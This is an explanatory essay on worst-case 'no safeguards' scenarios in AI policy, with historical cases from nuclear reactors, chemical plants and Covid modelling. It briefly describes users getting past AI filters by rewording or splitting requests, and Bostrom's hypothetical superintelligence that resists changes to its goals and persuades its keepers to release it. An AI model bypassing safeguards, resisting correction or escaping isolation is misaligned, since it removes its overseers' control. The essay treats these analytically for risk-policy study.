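# Worst-case AI scenarios that assume no safeguards, and their use in policy

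## What it means to assume that safeguards are absent

A no-safeguards scenario is a description or calculation of the harm an AI system could do if some or all of the protections against it were missing. The harm may come from misuse, such as someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, or from misalignment, where the system acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Such scenarios appear in thought experiments, forecasts, legislation, AI companies' safety policies and laboratory tests. Critics object that they describe systems nobody would release, because real systems have protections. Defenders reply that people need to know what harm a protection must prevent to judge how strong it has to be, and that protections are sometimes missing, faulty or easy to bypass.

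Either side can be right about a given scenario, depending on which protections it leaves out and how people use the result.

### Three layers

A safeguard is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe. This definition is broad, so it helps to sort safeguards by where they operate. The examples below come mostly from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

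Some safeguards are built into the model, the trained network that produces the answers. Developers can keep dangerous material, such as virology papers, out of the training data. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, even when users try to trick it.

Other safeguards operate outside the model while people use it. Classifiers detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. Monitoring identifies users who show signs of malicious intent, and the developer can then revoke their access. Isolation, or "sandboxing", keeps an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world. The developer can also limit who gets access at all.

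Society provides the remaining layer of safeguards. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals can draw on vaccine stockpiles, and a firm with offline backups can restore its computers after an attack. These downstream defences act where the harm would occur, and most of them would be useful even if AI did not exist.

Other authors classify safeguards slightly differently, though the exact division matters little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into data, model, system and ecosystem levels. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities, has separate chapters on building trustworthy systems, on control and on societal resilience.

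The claim "without safeguards, this model could help a novice make a dangerous virus" can mean three different things, depending on which safeguards are assumed absent. The speaker may have tested a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse harmful requests, in which case the product on sale may still have its refusals and filters. Or the speaker may mean an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Such a model can be run without the developer's filters and monitoring, and further training can remove its refusals. Or the speaker may be assuming that no DNA company checks its orders. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

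### Risk before and after safeguards

Unmitigated risk is the risk analysts estimate before counting safeguards. Residual risk is what remains after they count the safeguards and the chance that those safeguards fail. Business manuals usually call unmitigated risk "inherent risk". NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, repeats a common corporate definition: the risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management". Read literally, this definition excludes only the organisation's own actions, so an estimate of an AI company's inherent risk would still count outside safeguards such as the screening of DNA orders.

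The same guide distinguishes an organisation's actual residual risk from the residual risk it is willing to bear, and the first should not exceed the second. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, points out that some risk always remains, and an identifiable person has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. That decision needs a stated risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it can be unclear what residual risk AI companies consider acceptable when they have not defined a tolerance.

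A hypothetical example shows how much the two kinds of risk can differ. Suppose that an AI system would have a 1% chance per year of causing some catastrophe if it had no safeguards. Its three safeguards are the model's training to refuse, a classifier, and monitoring of users. Each fails 10% of the time, and the catastrophe happens only if all three fail together. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the residual risk is 0.1% of 1%, or 0.001% per year.

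The three safeguards could also fail from a shared cause. Thieves might copy the model, run it on their own machines without the classifier or the monitoring, and train the refusals away. If something like this disables all three safeguards 5% of the time, and they fail independently as before in the other 95%, the chance of a triple failure becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1%. Residual risk is then about 0.05% a year, roughly fifty times the figure for independent failures, although no single safeguard has become much worse.

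| Assumption (all figures invented) | Chance that every safeguard fails | Risk per year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 1% | 100 years |
| Three safeguards, independent failures | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100,000 years |
| Three safeguards, shared cause 5% of the time | 5.1% | 0.051% | 2,000 years |
| Four safeguards, shared cause 5% of the time | 5.0% | 0.050% | 2,000 years |
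| Three safeguards that always fail together | 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

As the fourth row shows, adding another safeguard of the same quality would cut the figure for independent failures tenfold, but would do almost nothing against a cause that disables all the safeguards together.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. It is the persistent weakness of defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards, because the layers are worthwhile only to the extent that they fail independently. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US nuclear regulator's description of defence in depth, in which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

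It is uncertain how far AI safeguards tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten will fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They then compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the conditions are common to several techniques. One such condition is a developer's unwillingness to accept the extra expense or lower performance that safety usually involves (a "safety tax"), since a developer that rejects one technique for this reason will probably reject the next. Their analysis is theoretical and does not draw on measured failure rates. Some empirical support comes from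 a related finding, reported in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), that the errors of different AI models grow more correlated as the models become more capable. This makes one model less dependable as a filter or monitor for another.

So people can agree about the 1% and still want different policies. Those who trust the independent figure may see no reason to delay a release. Those who worry about theft will want money spent on guarding the model rather than on a fourth filter. Those who doubt that the developer will install the safeguards can rely only on the 1%, and may want a ban.

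### Is there such a thing as "no controls"?

The 1% is also the hardest number in the example to defend. *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, a post from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a quantitative method of risk analysis, illustrates the problem with a bank and its cafeteria. The bank will want to rate its cash-management service as inherently riskier than the cafeteria. But a cafeteria with literally no controls has no sanitation, no refrigeration and no vetting of the cook, and people may die there. Almost any activity is high-risk on those terms. The post reports that risk managers, when asked to describe their "no controls" state, always leave plenty of controls in it without noticing. If the starting figure is that vague, a residual risk derived from it is no more reliable.

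The objection applies to AI with little change. A scenario in which a chatbot helps to cause an epidemic "with no safeguards" nearly always assumes, rightly, that hospitals and police still exist and that laboratory work is still difficult. The scenario therefore includes some safeguards, and somebody has chosen which ones to keep.

The post proposes starting instead from today's risk, with all safeguards in place, then identifying the most important controls and recalculating the risk without them, one at a time or in groups. In the invented example, removing the classifier raises the risk from 0.001% to 0.01% if failures are independent. With the shared cause, the risk rises only from 0.051% to about 0.06%, because most of it came from the theft. People can meaningfully debate estimates like these, unlike estimates of the risk of an AI system in a world without controls.

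### Four uses of the same scenario

Even a well-specified scenario can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. It can be used to trigger duties, so that a developer must take certain precautions if its system could do a certain thing with its safeguards off. Company policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, work this way. It can be used as a stress test, in which someone assumes that a particular safeguard has failed and checks whether the rest still work. It can be used to measure a safeguard's value, which is the difference between the harm with it and the harm without it. Or it can be used to forecast what will happen.

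A scenario has to be likely only if it is used as a forecast. A scenario used as a trigger has to identify the systems that need safeguards, and it can do this even if those safeguards will then prevent the scenario. The most common mistake is to quote such a scenario as a prediction. In the example, reporting "a 1% chance of catastrophe each year" overstates the residual risk by a factor of about twenty if the shared cause exists and a thousand if it does not.

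The opposite mistake gets less attention and is arguably worse. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.001% because they expect the developer to install three good safeguards. A legislator concludes from the forecast that the risk is negligible and drops the requirement to install the safeguards. The low number depended on the safeguards, so it can't be a reason for doing without them.

The three safeguards might pass every stress test in which one of them fails, because the other two usually hold, but the tester would learn nothing about theft.

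With yardsticks the difficulty is the baseline. Measured against nothing at all, the first safeguard in the example lowers the risk from 1% to 0.1%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. An identical safeguard added third, to two that already work independently, lowers it from 0.01% to 0.001%, a gain a hundred times smaller. A company that advertises the first figure for a filter that is really the third in line has exaggerated its value. (Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, raises the same problem from the side of the harm.)

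### Planning for the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however likely that outcome is. It seems to avoid the arithmetic of the usual alternative, expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

In the invented example, expected value and maximin can lead to different decisions. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and withholding the system would lead to 20 deaths a year because its medical uses are lost. Without safeguards, releasing the system causes an expected 100 deaths a year, so expected value favours withholding it. With the three safeguards, the expected toll falls to about 5, or 0.1 if failures are independent, and expected value favours release. Maximin favours withholding the system in every case, because the worst outcome of release is 10,000 deaths whether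 its probability is 1% or 0.001%. Making the catastrophe less likely does not change that, though a safeguard that makes it smaller, such as a vaccine stockpile, can. Someone who applies maximin to a no-safeguards scenario will therefore not be persuaded by most of what developers can offer, short of a guarantee.

Maximin is generally unreasonable where probabilities are available. Its defenders have in mind what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) reviews the case for using the rule there in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The case starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin plausible when probabilities are unavailable, when the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and when the alternatives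 include outcomes one can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner, who turned this into a principle for environmental regulation, added that the threat must be "realistic". Sunstein notes in a footnote that this requirement is puzzling, since anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already made some judgement of probability. The same puzzle arises in deciding whether a scenario without safeguards is realistic enough to count.

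Sunstein himself argues that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, when the possible gains do not differ hugely, and when following the rule does not lead to very large losses. He gives the example of a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, with no probabilities available. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, which seems a poor way to avoid a loss of that size. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he argued that the rule is generally a bad one for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being.

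For AI, the condition about gains is the hard one to meet. Sunstein sees no basis for stating the probability that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years, so there may be the kind of uncertainty that maximin requires. But he thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that pure uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can often at least put bounds on a probability.

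Precautions also have worst cases. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* argues that because there are risks on all sides, a rule against every risk forbids every possible step, including doing nothing. A ban on an AI system might, at worst, deprive the world of a treatment for the next epidemic. Maximin requires the worst case of each option, and a no-safeguards scenario supplies only one. A society that spends all it has on removing one uncertain catastrophe may also have nothing left for hazards that are less severe, though still very bad, and 90% likely.

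Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if that means taking too many, when a catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He objects when people identify a worst case and conclude, without considering the cost, that it must be eliminated.

### What people actually disagree about

Once a scenario names the safeguards it leaves out, much of the remaining argument is about facts.

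It is uncertain whether anyone will build the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but described risk management as still largely voluntary and competition as a pressure to put speed first. No single firm has much reason to pay for downstream defences, because their benefits are spread so widely.

The 10% failure rate in the example was invented, and there is no agreed real figure to replace it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the overall effectiveness of developers' measures uncertain and recorded significant disagreement about whether current approaches are enough. The 2026 edition found little concrete evidence of any kind about society's defences against AI-related harm.

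Safeguards can also fail because people deliberately get round them. Users have obtained harmful outputs by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Such attacks had become less successful by the time of the 2026 edition, but their success rate was still relatively high. If each rewording has an independent 10% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Monitoring that shuts the account after the second attempt would reduce that to 19%, but it would not stop someone who has downloaded the model.

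## Earlier uses: reactors, chemical plants and epidemics

People calculated harm without safeguards long before they did it for AI. American officials did it for nuclear reactors in 1957 and have required it of chemical plants since the 1990s, and British epidemiologists did it for Covid-19 in March 2020. The US government also required worst-case analysis in environmental reviews for eight years, then dropped the requirement.

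### A reactor whose containment fails

In the mid-1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, and the companies wanted to know who would pay for a serious accident. Congress was considering a bill on the question and asked how large the damage could be. The AEC answered in *Theoretical possibilities and consequences of major accidents in large nuclear power plants* (1957), which Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared and which is usually known by its report number, WASH-740.

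No commercial nuclear plant was yet running in the United States, so the Brookhaven team used a hypothetical one. The plant produced 500 megawatts of heat, stood about 30 miles from a major city, and had a sealed containment building around its reactor. The team assumed the reactor had run for 180 days, long enough for radioactive fission products (the fragments of split uranium atoms) to build up almost to their maximum level.

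The team then worked through three accidents. In the mildest, the fission products escape from the reactor core but the containment building holds them in, and probably nobody outside gets hurt. In the middle one, the building leaks gases, iodine and a little strontium, and between 2 and 900 people die. In the worst, half of all the fission products reach the open air. That accident kills between 0 and 3,400 people, injures up to 43,000, and causes between $500,000 and about $7 billion of property damage, depending largely on the weather.

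People remember the highest figures in those ranges. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the accident behind them in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) as a sudden loss of cooling water followed by the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment. The calculation therefore leaves out two engineered safeguards but keeps the 30 miles between the plant and the city. It was not strictly the worst case, since certain weather, combined with other extreme conditions, could do even more damage, according to the original report. A comparison with the mildest accident shows that the containment building prevents nearly all the damage.

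WASH-740 gives no firm estimate of how likely the worst accident was. Some of the reactor experts consulted refused to give a number. The others put the chance between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, figures that the report says had "no demonstrable basis in fact". With 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, the most pessimistic figure gives an average of three deaths a year. The report expresses this as a yearly risk of one in 50 million for each American, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. The most optimistic figure gives three deaths every 10,000 years. The Atomic Energy Commission's abstract called a catastrophic accident "extremely unlikely".

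The vagueness did not matter much for Congress's purpose. An insurer has to know how large a claim could be as well as how often to expect one, and this claim could be far larger than the market would cover. In its report to Congress that July, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) said that insurance companies had formed pools offering up to $60 million of cover per installation. WASH-740's top figure was more than a hundred times that. General Electric was building the Dresden plant in Illinois for the utility Commonwealth Edison, and one of its executives told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission, that the company would stop work on the plant if the bill failed.

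Both sides used the study. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the committee that it showed the need for strict regulation and for the bill. Representative Chet Holifield, the committee's only dissenter, used the worst case to argue that the government was taking on a liability of several billion dollars and subsidising an industry. President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Congress had used the worst case to show that private insurance was inadequate, but the act did not provide enough to pay for it either. It added $500 million of government indemnity to the private insurance and capped total liability at the sum of the two, $560 million, about a twelfth of the $7 billion.

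### What the probabilities added

WASH-740 had served its purpose, but it later became a burden to the AEC, which had published it. Opponents of nuclear power quoted it constantly, and a later AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called it an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, which Wellock considers a major mistake. Reactors had grown and contained more fission products, so the update estimated worse consequences. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

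The AEC also tried to estimate the probability of a major accident. One contractor, which had very little operating data, could conclude only that such an accident would happen at most once in every 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have two a year. Another method put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year of operation. The AEC's staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update. In 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue, the AEC concluded that it had to release the update.

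By then the AEC had commissioned a replacement, directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The AEC's motives were partly political, and one senior manager hoped the new study would "bury" WASH-740. But the engineering had also improved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, explained that Brookhaven had set out to find an upper limit when the methods and plant designs needed for a realistic estimate did not yet exist.

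His team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from a system that has failed and works backwards to the pumps, valves and human errors that could have caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment fails one time in 10. If the failures are independent, a large release happens once in a million years. WASH-1400 did this for thousands of accident paths and combined the results with weather and population data.

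The team estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought that most such accidents would kill nobody. The largest accident they reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and had a probability of about one in a billion. The largest property damage they estimated was about $14 billion, with a similar probability.

The worst case in WASH-1400 had 3,300 early deaths, compared with 3,400 in WASH-740, and twice the property damage, although its summary said that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences. The comparison is rough, because WASH-1400 dealt with much larger reactors and assumed that people would evacuate. Still, nuclear power looked safer in 1975 mainly because WASH-1400 estimated how rarely the safeguards would all fail, not because it found that the consequences of failure were mild.

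Critics therefore focused on the probabilities, citing incomplete data, faulty calculations and too little peer review. They particularly objected to the comparisons with plane crashes and other hazards, whose frequencies were far better known than those of reactor accidents. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, partly rejected the study.

Two months after that, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had put the chance of a core melt at one in 200 a year for 100 reactors, or about 2% at most over the years since the study's publication. One accident cannot refute that estimate. The study's more useful contribution was to correct earlier assumptions about the likelihood and causes of a meltdown. According to Wellock, the industry had long repeated that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million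 event. Rasmussen's draft put it at one in 17,000, almost sixty times as likely, and traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than to the giant pipe break that designers had planned for. Three Mile Island was an accident of this smaller kind, and its containment building held.

WASH-740 could not have helped anyone find those weaknesses, because it assumed that the emergency cooling and the containment had failed and did not examine why they might fail.

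### Chemical plants and the ten-minute release

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plant owners to calculate a release with some safeguards missing, and specifies which ones. Its Risk Management Program covers sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. The rules, titled *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, are in Title 40, Part 68 of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

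For a toxic gas, the owner assumes that the largest amount held in any single vessel or pipe escapes over ten minutes. In CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, the release rate is therefore the total quantity divided by ten. If a tank could hold 10 tonnes but a written operating limit keeps it to 8, the worst case is a release of 0.8 tonnes a minute. The owner then works out how far the gas would travel before it became too dilute to cause serious harm, assuming calm, stable air that disperses it slowly.

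Suppose also that the tank has an automatic valve that would stop a leak after one minute. The owner may not count the valve, but may count a building around the tank if it would survive the accident and slow the gas down. According to *Accidental releases analyzing worst case scenarios*, a summary by South Carolina's environmental regulator (SCDHEC), the rule allows only administrative controls and passive mitigation.

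Passive safeguards, such as walls and dikes, work without people, machinery or a power supply, and they can change how a liquid release is calculated. The EPA has owners assume that a toxic liquid spills all at once and forms a pool, which then evaporates. For a gas kept liquid by refrigeration, EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios with gases liquified by refrigeration* says the owner can assume an evaporating pool only if a passive barrier would hold the liquid more than a centimetre deep. Otherwise the owner must assume that the whole quantity escapes as gas over ten minutes.

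Active safeguards depend on something happening at the right moment: a sensor has to detect the leak, a pump has to start, or an operator has to be awake. A fire or a power cut can stop several of them at once, which is another example of the common-cause problem. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The refrigeration that should have kept the chemical stable and the flare that should have burned off escaping gas were both out of service.

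The distinction between operating limits and valves is not perfectly principled, because an operating limit is an administrative control and depends on people as much as any valve does. The best defence of it is probably that the limit has to hold before an accident, when an inspector can check it, whereas the valve has to work during one.

Owners of all but the least hazardous processes must also analyse an "alternative" release that is more likely than the worst case, such as a hose splitting during a delivery or someone overfilling a tank. Under this part of the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Alternative release scenario analysis*, owners may include active and passive systems that would survive whatever caused the release, so the automatic valve counts. They must also consider the plant's accidents over the previous five years. Owners must analyse both kinds of release because a fire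 brigade that planned only for the worst case might prepare to evacuate half a town but have no plan for a split hose, which is the accident it will probably face.

The worst case mostly works as a trigger, in the sense of the previous section. EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed* explains that a process can qualify for Program 1, the tier with the lightest duties, only if its worst-case release would not reach any place where the public might be exposed. A company can get into that tier by storing less of the chemical or building a wall, but not by installing better alarms, so the rule rewards changes that do not rely on anything working in an emergency.

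Owners send both kinds of scenario to the EPA under the rule's *Offsite consequence analysis* section in the Code of Federal Regulations, and local emergency planners can use them. In 1999 Congress restricted public access to the worst cases because it feared terrorists would use them to choose targets.

The EPA's worst-case scenario makes sense even if nobody believes that a tank will empty itself in ten minutes. The EPA has fixed the quantity, the time and the weather, so two plants with the same tank get the same result, and a company that wants a different result has to change the plant. However, the result does not show which plant is more likely to have an accident, because a careless operator and a careful one can have the same worst case.

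### Half a million deaths if nobody acted

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. The report examined how far measures such as isolation and school closure could slow the new coronavirus before a vaccine existed. The team simulated individual people who met at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infections would be fatal.

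With no measures against the virus, their model projected that 81% of the population would catch it and that 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A rough check gives a similar figure for Great Britain. If 81% of its 65 million people caught the virus and 0.9% of those infected died, there would be about 474,000 deaths.

These results apply "in the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", a caveat that opens the sentence introducing them. Earlier, the report also calls it highly likely that people would change their behaviour considerably even without government orders. The 510,000 figure therefore leaves out both government safeguards and people's own caution.

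The figure was not a true worst case, though. The British toll rose to 550,000 if each infected person infected 2.6 others. The figure also left out people who would die because hospitals were full, and in this scenario the need for intensive care peaked at more than 30 times what either country could supply. That omission made the figure too low, although another had the opposite effect. The World Economic Forum (2020) nevertheless presented it to a wide audience under the heading "Do nothing" and called it the worst-case scenario.

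The authors' argument for strict measures did not really depend on the 510,000. They compared several policies:

| Policy in Great Britain | Projected deaths | Peak need for intensive care, against capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times |
| Isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s, for about three months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times |
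| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone, on and off over two years | 85,000 to 98,000 | About twice |
| The same, with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700 to 39,000 | Within capacity |

The second row mattered most because Britain had been considering a similar policy, "mitigation", which would slow the epidemic without stopping it. Ferguson and colleagues found that mitigation would exceed hospital capacity many times over, and called this perhaps their most significant conclusion. They had reached it only in the previous few days, when data from Italy and Britain showed that patients would need twice as much intensive care as planners had assumed. They concluded that "suppression", driving infections down and keeping them down, was the only viable strategy at that time. They added that its social and economic effects would be profound and that it might not succeed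 in the long term.

The White House issued distancing guidelines the same day, and Britain went into lockdown a week later. The report said its results had informed policy in the UK and other countries. It is hard to establish how much difference it made, because Italy had already locked down and the hospital figures were getting worse anyway.

On 25 March Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators took this as a retreat from the estimate of half a million. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, checked a magazine report of his evidence and found that he was describing an epidemic with restrictions in place and extra hospital capacity. Both figures could have been right, because they assumed different conditions. The 20,000 figure was also much closer to those in the bottom row of the table than to those in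 the top row.

### Why nobody can mark the 510,000 right or wrong

The projection was that about 510,000 people would die if nobody acted. People did act, so the actual death toll reflects lockdowns, distancing and eventually vaccines, and does not directly test the projection. A low toll would have been equally consistent with a correct projection followed by effective measures and with a projection that was far too high followed by measures that achieved little.

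This is a problem for both the modellers' defenders and their critics. Anyone can issue a terrible warning and, when nothing terrible happens, claim that the warning prevented it. Looking only at the warnings that people ignored doesn't help, because those were probably less convincing, and a poor record among them would be weak evidence about the rest.

Imperial College London's later article *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reported an estimate of the deaths prevented in 11 European countries up to early May 2020. The researchers took the deaths their model predicted without interventions, subtracted the actual deaths, and attributed the difference to the interventions. If the model overestimated deaths without interventions, it overestimated the lives saved by the same amount. The estimate may be reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the original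 projection was right. It also risks crediting governments with precautions that people would have taken anyway, which Report 9 had predicted would be extensive.

Some parts of a projection like this can be tested. Researchers can check its inputs, such as the share of infections that are fatal, for which Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4%. They can look at places that did less, although hardly any place did nothing. They can also check the predictions whose conditions were met. Britain did lock down, so Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths can be fairly tested. It was too low, since the country passed 20,000 hospital deaths one month after he spoke. That error doesn't prove the 510,000 figure, but it was on the optimistic side, which makes it hard to portray the team as simply alarmist.

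Report 9 at least made such checks possible by publishing a number for each policy in advance. WASH-740 described three accidents to Congress, but in practice it provided one frightening figure.

### The worst-case rule that the United States dropped

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking major actions. In the early 1970s the AEC left the most severe reactor accidents out of its statements because it considered them not credible. According to Wellock, the EPA kept asking the AEC to explain why, and the AEC eventually pointed to Rasmussen's unfinished study.

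In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that supervised these statements, issued a general rule for cases where important information was missing. If an agency could not get the information, or could get it only at exorbitant cost, it could go ahead, but it had to include a worst-case analysis. It also had to indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was, as WASH-740's critics would have wanted. The rule sensibly aimed to stop agencies from treating missing information as evidence of safety.

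The rule set no limit on how bad a case an agency had to analyze. In 1983 one federal appeals court required an analysis of a supertanker losing its whole cargo in Galveston Bay, and another required one on the possibility that a herbicide caused cancer. An opponent could always think of a worse case than the one an agency had described, and sue. The Council came to believe that the rule was producing endless speculation and drawing attention away from a project's more likely effects, and it replaced the rule in 1986.

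Under the replacement, agencies no longer had to invent a disaster, but they still had to disclose what they did not know, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the reasonably foreseeable effects. The Council stated that these effects included low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture.

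The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents feared it would harm air quality and a herd of mule deer. A lower court had faulted the impact statement partly because it lacked a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously held that the Act itself had never required one and that the Council had good reasons for dropping its rule.

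In the same case, the opponents wanted the Forest Service to have a complete plan for reducing the damage before it issued the permit. The Court also declined to require this, but it did require a reasonably full discussion of possible measures, because without it nobody could properly judge how severe the harm would be. Since the agency did not have to commit to those measures, a project could look acceptable because of protections that nobody later provides.

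The survival of the EPA's chemical rule suggests that worst-case rules can work. The most likely reason it lasted is that the EPA specifies the worst case, down to the ten-minute release, so a plant owner knows when the calculation is finished. The Council's 1978 rule did not specify one, so agencies could never be sure they had done enough.

The same argument has since come up over climate change. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which criticised, among other things, agencies' use of RCP 8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gases add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. The scenario assumes high emissions and no climate policy. The order describes it as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, including coal use that exceeds recoverable reserves, and notes that scientists have warned against presenting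 it as a likely outcome. It tells agencies to rely on such scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise relevant to the decision.

Presenting a path without climate policy as the expected future is the same mistake as reading Report 9's 510,000 as a forecast, and an agency can correct it by changing the label. The complaint about coal is more serious because it concerns the hazard rather than the missing safeguards. If the coal isn't there, nobody could burn it even if governments abandoned every climate policy, and a sea wall designed for the scenario's level of warming may be higher than necessary. Warming could still reach that level in another way, for instance if the climate turned out to be more sensitive to emissions than most scientists expect.

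## The paperclip maximiser and the reply that nobody would build it

Unlike reactors, chemical tanks and viruses, the machine in the best-known worst-case AI scenario has a goal. It pursues making paperclips at everyone's expense. The usual reply is that no competent engineer would build such a machine. If that is true, the scenario leaves out safeguards that real developers would always include, and policymakers can learn little from it about what to expect.

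### What Bostrom wrote

The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions paperclips only twice in his short paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first mention is in a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. One difference is that it need not have human motives. It might want only to serve humanity, but it might equally have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal.

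Later he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, so that it starts to turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In a subtler version, the superintelligence creates a world that people today might think they want, but which has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

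Bostrom expects a superintelligence to resist changes to its goals because an agent judges every option by the goals it has now. If its top goal is X, replacing X with Y would make X less likely to be achieved, so it has a reason to refuse. He offered this argument as reassurance, since it implies that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly. But it also implies that one that starts out maximising paperclips will keep doing so, which is why he thought the choice of the initial goal so important.

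The scenario assumes that one safeguard, the programmers' care in setting the goal, has failed. Bostrom gives reasons to think that others would fail too. AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, leaving little time for corrections. If people kept the machine on an isolated computer, it might persuade them to let it out. For this he cited a web page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about an experiment in which a person played the AI, which is weak evidence. Someone who expects slower progress or better isolation can accept everything Bostrom says about goals and still reject the ending.

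He still thought people would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help with other dangers, such as the use of nanotechnology in war.

### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, called such scenarios "self-refuting" in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He argued that they require humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to transmute elements but causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

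The complaint about misunderstanding does not fit Bostrom's version, in which the programmers install the wrong goal rather than give an order that the machine misunderstands. The machine could know that they had wanted something else and still have no reason to act on it. Pinker separates intelligence from goals when he argues that a clever machine would not automatically want power: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, it would not automatically want what its designers meant. He adds that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install that ability, but a machine can balance only the goals it has.

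Pinker's objection is stronger against the popular retelling, in which someone asks for paperclips and the machine takes the request too literally. A system that could not tell what people meant would be a poor product, and its makers would notice.

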